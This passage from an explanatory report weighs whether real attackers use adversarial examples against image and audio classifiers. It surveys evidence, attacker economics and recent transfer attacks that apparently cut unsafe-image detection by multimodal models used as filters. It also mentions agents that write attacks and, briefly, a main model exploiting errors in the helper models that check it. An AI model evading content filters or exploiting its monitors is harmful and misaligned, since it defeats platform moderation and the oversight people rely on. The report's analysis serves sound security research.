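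The designers reported that Fawkes protected users more than 95% of the time, and every time against the commercial services they tested. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) found that the protection does not last. A company can keep the photographs it has collected and process them again when a better network comes out. It can also run Fawkes on its own photographs and train a network to recognise faces despite the changes, or to detect altered pictures.

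The underlying problem is that Fawkes users have to choose a perturbation when they post a photograph and cannot take back copies that others have made, whereas an attacker who uses an adversarial example can test it against the current model and change it if it fails. Any unaltered photograph already online also gives the company a correct example to train on.

The downloads show that many people outside research want this kind of tool, but not how many of them posted altered photographs or whether any recogniser in real use failed to identify someone as a result. Similar information is missing about people who wear patterned clothing such as noRecognition's.

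### What practitioners say

Surveys could reveal attacks that companies never disclose. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, mostly about how much access outsiders have to their systems. About 35% described a system that met the conditions for a black-box attack, and 4.1% described one that met the conditions for a white-box attack.

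The next table compares how many queries outsiders could send with how many published attacks need. The last column comes from an earlier overview of 11 black-box attacks and uses the lowest number reported for each.

| Queries | Practitioners whose system allows this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
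| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only about 24% of the practitioners said their systems would allow 1,000 or more, so many published attacks would not have been possible on most of these systems. An attack that succeeds within about 20 queries, as DPAttack did on commercial labelling services, would also suit systems that allow fewer than 100. The survey covered AI of all kinds, so the figures could differ for image and audio classifiers. Grosse and colleagues also recruited volunteers through personal contacts and online communities, although the sample resembled those of other surveys.

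The survey shows how many systems are open to attack, not how many attackers have tried. Grosse and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which practitioners reported evasion attacks on their systems. But "evasion" can include a blurred logo, so such reports do not establish that anyone optimised an input.

Many practitioners doubt that attackers bother with these attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues recall a 2022 research seminar at which people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". According to Eykholt and colleagues, surveys suggest that practitioners are either unaware of adversarial attacks or unconcerned about them. Lack of concern could reflect experience, but a team that has never heard of adversarial examples is unlikely to recognise one in its logs, so the lack of reports from such teams is weak evidence that they haven't been attacked.

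### How much the silence shows

A successful attack on a classifier usually looks like an ordinary mistake. Suppose a filter misses 5,000 forbidden pictures a day, and 50 of them contain an optimised perturbation. A reviewer who checks 100 of the missed pictures will see one of those 50 on average. The reviewer could easily mistake a faint perturbation for compression damage, and would need the original picture to measure it.

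Failed attacks can be just as hard to recognise. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, such as long runs of queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the end. If an early layer stopped a query-based attack, the company would probably record it as automated activity, and nobody would have a reason to look for perturbations in the images.

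Companies also have little reason to publicize successful attacks, since a report embarrasses the provider and may help other attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues could study the phishing pages only because a security company agreed to share its data. The face-verification frauds became public through police and courts, which get involved when someone loses money. An advertiser who gets a picture past a filter is much less likely to end up in court.

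The lack of reported attacks is still some evidence that attackers don't use these methods, because researchers have looked for them. Yuan and colleagues examined thousands of altered pictures, Apruzzese and colleagues examined pages from a working detector, and both found only simple edits. These searches are better evidence than the lack of news reports because they covered material that attackers had produced.

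If each real attack had an independent 1% chance of becoming public, there would be a 61% chance that 50 attacks all stayed hidden, but less than a 1% chance that 500 did. The 1% is only a guess, and attacks by the same group would probably come to light together, which makes it more likely that all of them stay hidden. But on any similar assumption, the lack of public cases is fairly good evidence that criminals do not use optimised attacks routinely, and almost no evidence that a few skilled groups have never used them.

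## How serious is the threat compared with simpler ways to evade a classifier?

Someone who wants a classifier to make a mistake can usually choose between several methods. A rational attacker would choose a computed perturbation only under four conditions:

1. The classifier's error is worth something to the attacker.
2. The attacker can test inputs on the target, or has a surrogate good enough to make testing unnecessary.
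3. The input has to look or sound normal to someone.
4. No cheaper method works as well.

The fourth condition depends on success rates as well as costs. Suppose a computed perturbation succeeds with probability s and costs C, while a cruder method succeeds with probability s′ and costs C′. If success is worth G, the perturbation is the better choice when

(s − s′) · G > C − C′

For example, a blurred picture might get past a filter 60% of the time at a cost of 1 cent, and a computed perturbation 90% of the time at a cost of 31 cents. The perturbation is the better choice only if getting the picture through is worth more than $1. If the attacker can blur the picture differently and try again, two independent attempts succeed 84% of the time, and getting the picture through has to be worth almost $5 before the perturbation is the better choice.

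*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by how freely they can choose the input. Under the strictest rule, the attacker receives an image and may change it only in ways that nobody could detect. Under looser rules, the attacker only has to preserve the input's content or avoid suspicion, and some attackers can submit anything. The researchers looked for a real product whose attackers would have to follow the strictest rule and found no convincing example.

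### Five uses compared

The table applies the conditions to five common uses of classifiers.

| Use | Value of an error | Testing or surrogate | Need to look or sound normal | Cheaper rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | An audience for banned material | Easy if the attacker can rent a similar model | Content must stay recognisable | Cropping, blurring or covering |
| Face verification | Often large | Possible, but failed attempts may lock an account | Little, unless a guard is watching | Stolen or synthetic face |
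| Smart speaker | Usually small or uncertain | Easy on a device the attacker owns | Only when someone is listening | Replayed or cloned voice |
| Copyright matching | Viewers or advertising money | Easy, by uploading | Content must stay enjoyable | Change of speed or pitch, or cropping |
| Road sign | Unclear | Hard without the same car | Only to passing drivers | Removing or covering the sign |

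Content filters come closest to meeting all four conditions. Only the fourth is in doubt, because cropping, blurring and visible noise have been enough for the advertisers whose pictures researchers have studied. But these edits spoil the picture, and a filter's owner can train it to recognise them. A computed perturbation makes more sense for someone selling pictures to customers who care about quality. It also suits someone who would lose a valuable account after a few flagged uploads, since an attacker using a transfer attack can upload a single finished image.

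The possible gain is much larger in face verification, but often nobody is watching the camera, so a fraudster can submit an animated photograph of the account's owner, as in the Shanghai tax fraud. Gilmer and colleagues expect an intruder at a guarded entrance to prefer a good prosthetic disguise to patterned glasses, because the disguise fools the guard as well as the software. Adding a perturbation to a synthetic face could still help an attacker if the system has a detector that rejects synthetic video. Attacks of this kind exist for voice systems, but none of the face-verification frauds described earlier shows signs of one.

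Gilmer and colleagues point out that hiding a command to a smart speaker only makes sense under narrow assumptions. Someone has to be in the room, or the attacker could play the command openly. The device also has to carry out the command without a spoken reply, or the person would notice. If the device checks who is speaking, the attacker can replay a recording of the owner or clone the owner's voice. A hidden command would be most useful in a song or video that reaches thousands of homes where people are listening, but the attacker would not know which devices had carried out the command or what those devices controlled, so it would be hard to profit.

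Copyright matching fails the third condition most clearly, because the audience wants the attacker to succeed. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of an illegal stream of a boxing match. Viewers will tolerate odd cropping, a wide border or a film of a television screen, as long as they can follow the fight. For music, changing the speed or pitch serves the same purpose and takes seconds. A computed perturbation would be worthwhile only if the matching system could still identify the edited copies or the uploader wanted nearly perfect sound.

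Road sign classifiers are the easiest to evade by simpler means. An attacker can knock a stop sign over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. These methods require no knowledge of machine learning and work in any light. Published adversarial attacks on signs, by contrast, rarely fooled recent commercial cars. Gilmer and colleagues add that self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since signs blow over in storms. The one advantage of a perturbation is that human drivers still see a normal sign and are less likely to report it. That would matter to someone who wanted to harm only automated cars or keep the attack working for weeks, but it is hard to say who would gain from either.

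A similar argument applies to number plates. If a camera misreads a plate and the wrong driver is fined, that driver can contest the fine, and a person will then look at the photograph. A spray or retractable cover that makes the plate unreadable to the camera also stops the person from reading it.

### The case for worrying less

Gilmer and colleagues argue that defence researchers have prepared for the wrong attacker, not that classifiers are safe. They found well over fifty papers that used much the same rules, in which the attacker starts from a random image and may change it only slightly. Real attackers can usually choose another image or make a larger change.

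Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist small changes to every pixel. Other researchers fooled it by drawing a line across the digit at a random angle, which took a median of six queries. They also reduced its accuracy to zero with an attack that changed only the background. People could still read the digits in both cases.

A defence that lowers a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images helps attackers who submit unaltered images until one is misclassified. Such a defence can therefore reduce security even if it scores well in laboratory tests.

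Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), make the economic case from the defender's side. They argue that most applications have no immediate need for a model trained to resist attack. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. If all errors cost the same, the robust model breaks even when

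p · A = z

With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, robustness is worth at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

On ImageNet, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 17.4 percentage points, so attacks would have to make up about 22% of all inputs before its benefit outweighed that loss. PubDef, the defence against transfer attacks, lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points, so the threshold would be about 2%.

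These thresholds fall sharply if attacks do more damage than ordinary mistakes. If a successful attack does 100 times as much damage, adversarial training breaks even at about 0.3% and PubDef at about 0.02%. But the formula favors robust models, because it assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model does as well on attacks as on ordinary inputs. It also leaves out the extra cost of training.

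Raff and colleagues prefer to change the system around the model. A provider can require a credit card before answering queries, retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and have people check a random sample of decisions to estimate how common attacks are. They say the Chinese tax platform could have reduced its risk by using fingerprints or registering people in person and giving each one a cryptographic key. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) drew a similar lesson from testing Microsoft's systems, where access controls and permissions remained the most important protection.

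Raff and colleagues rate black-box evasion as a realistic threat, unlike most of the other attacks they consider. They think governments, banks and companies that supply models to many other businesses should take robustness seriously now. They based the ratings on their judgement because nobody has good data on how often such attacks occur.

### The case for worrying more

One of the best replies to Gilmer and colleagues comes from Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote their paper and helped to introduce FGSM. He objects that the number of errors a model makes is a poor measure of its security, because an attacker cares more about whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. Adversarial examples can have all three properties, whereas an ordinary mistake on one photograph may not help an attacker with any other.

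This matters because attack tools can be reused. The first person to build one may spend months on it, but if they publish the code, the next attacker pays only for computing time. The formula at the start of this section then gives a different result, even though the target hasn't changed. Raff and colleagues accept a version of this argument. They expect adversarial attacks to become the easiest remaining way in as companies fix their ordinary security problems, so they recommend robustness as a long-term goal.

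A related worry is that a model's flaws become harder to remove as more systems depend on it. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* argues that robustness has improved only modestly despite extensive research. It adds that many plans for making powerful AI safe rely on helper models to train or check a main model, which might learn to exploit the helpers' errors. The attacker would then be another AI system, and the cost of human labor would no longer deter attacks.

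Adversarial examples can also be important even if attackers are unlikely to use them. *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019) treats them as proof that classifiers can make obvious mistakes. A system that is safe only if its classifier never makes such a mistake is therefore unsafe, whether or not anyone has a reason to attack it. This is a good reason to study small perturbations, but it doesn't establish how much a provider should spend on stopping them.

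In the talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini offers a way to settle part of the dispute. Carlini judges studies on whether they offer new ideas, attack a real system and use a realistic threat model, and calls for more work that does all three. The suggested targets include content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers. Attacking real content filters would also show researchers where their current tools fail, because these filters, unlike laboratory models, limit queries and process images in unknown ways. Several of the tests on commercial services described earlier meet these criteria at least partly, but few compare the attack with the crude edits that a real attacker would try first.

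### Better surrogates

The clearest change by 2026 is in what an attacker can do without any queries. A provider can use a multimodal language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, as a content filter by asking it whether a picture breaks a rule. Many commercial models of this kind make some of the same errors as much smaller models that anyone can download.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, altered photographs so that three public versions of CLIP represented them much like a different, target picture. They compared the pictures in several of each network's later layers, because these layers had more in common with other models than the last layer alone. They changed each pixel by at most 16 grey levels. Ten commercial models described the altered photograph much like the target picture 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 65.5% for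 the best earlier method. In 2016, targeted attacks built on a single network almost never transferred to other networks.

The researchers also asked two models to check unsafe pictures, including sexual and violent ones. The attack cut the share detected by GPT-5.5 from 76.3% to 9.1%, and by Claude Opus 4.8 from 65.7% to 1.0%. Giving the models more time to reason did not reliably help. In a separate test of picture descriptions, the attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning.

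This is strong evidence that the second condition has become easier to meet for content filters. The attack took about four minutes per picture on one consumer graphics card, and the code is public. If the card rents for 50 cents an hour, each picture costs about 3 cents. But the test used general models with a moderation prompt, while a platform's own filter may have been trained for the task and sits behind other checks. Nie and colleagues compared their method with other transfer attacks, so the results don't show how much better it is than blurring or covering part of the same pictures.

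*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) found that queries now add little to a good transfer attack. The researchers covered parts of each picture, recorded how a model's description changed, and concentrated the perturbation on the parts that changed it most. When they did this with a public model, without querying the target, the attack succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using 121 queries to the target instead raised these rates by only four to six percentage points.

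Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's success rates are not directly comparable with those of Nie and colleagues. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used 100 pairs of pictures and counted an attack as successful at a similarity score of 0.3, whereas Nie and colleagues required more than 0.5. Both teams also tested an older method called M-Attack, which succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-5 under the lower threshold and 29% on GPT-5.4 under the higher one. The different thresholds might explain that gap, but on Anthropic's models M-Attack did better under the higher threshold (43%) than under the lower one (9%). The exact model versions may have differed, but such large disagreements suggest that details of the set-up can matter as much as the attack.

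Newer targets can be harder to fool. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) describes an attack that used a public model, ALBEF, to alter both pictures and captions. The test was whether a target could still tell if they matched. The attack succeeded about 73% of the time on two small GPT-4.1 models, but only 35% and 50% of the time on two small GPT-5 models. Attackers may therefore have to keep finding better surrogate models.

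The attackers submitted picture files directly, so these results mainly affect content filters, where an attacker can do the same. For that reason, none of the results makes road signs or smart speakers more attractive targets.

### Agents that write the attack

Attacks also require skilled labour, which AI agents could reduce. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious signature is more expensive than optimising an adversarial example. In the phishing contest described earlier, the two winners took 42 days and a lone competitor took 12. The fourth-placed team sent 9,982 queries that were probably automated and took little human effort.

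*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of agents. It gave them the paper and code for each of a set of published defences and asked for images that would defeat the defence. The best combination of agents broke 87% of the defences that had been rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 37% of those in the original research code. A version from March 2025 had reported a best result of 21% on the research code, so performance improved quickly. Agents have since become much better at programming, so the 2025 results probably understate what they can do now.

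The test is weaker evidence about black-box attacks, because the agents had the defence's code and could run the model themselves, while someone attacking a commercial filter can do neither. Progress has been similar on text models, where *Claudini* reports that agents given more than 30 published attacks invented better ones. There seems to be no comparable test of agents attacking a live image or audio service, and there is no documented case of criminals using agents to compute perturbations.

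Agents also reduce the labour that simpler methods require. An agent that can write a transfer attack can just as easily try hundreds of crops, blurs and colour changes, or generate a new synthetic face for each account. This should increase total evasion, but it gives attackers a reason to choose computed perturbations only where the simpler methods have stopped working.

### Classifiers that act alone

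An error is more useful to an attacker when no person reviews the classifier's decision, because nobody corrects it. But without a reviewer, the input doesn't have to look normal, so a crude edit can work as well as a subtle one. The tax platform that accepted animated photographs is an example.

Whether a computed perturbation avoids human reports better than a simpler method depends on who else sees the input. Social network users can recognise and report a forbidden picture whether its maker blurred it or added faint noise. Drivers are more likely to report a missing road sign than one that looks slightly worn. There seem to be no public figures on how many image and audio classifiers now act without human review, or on whether attacks increase when companies remove it.
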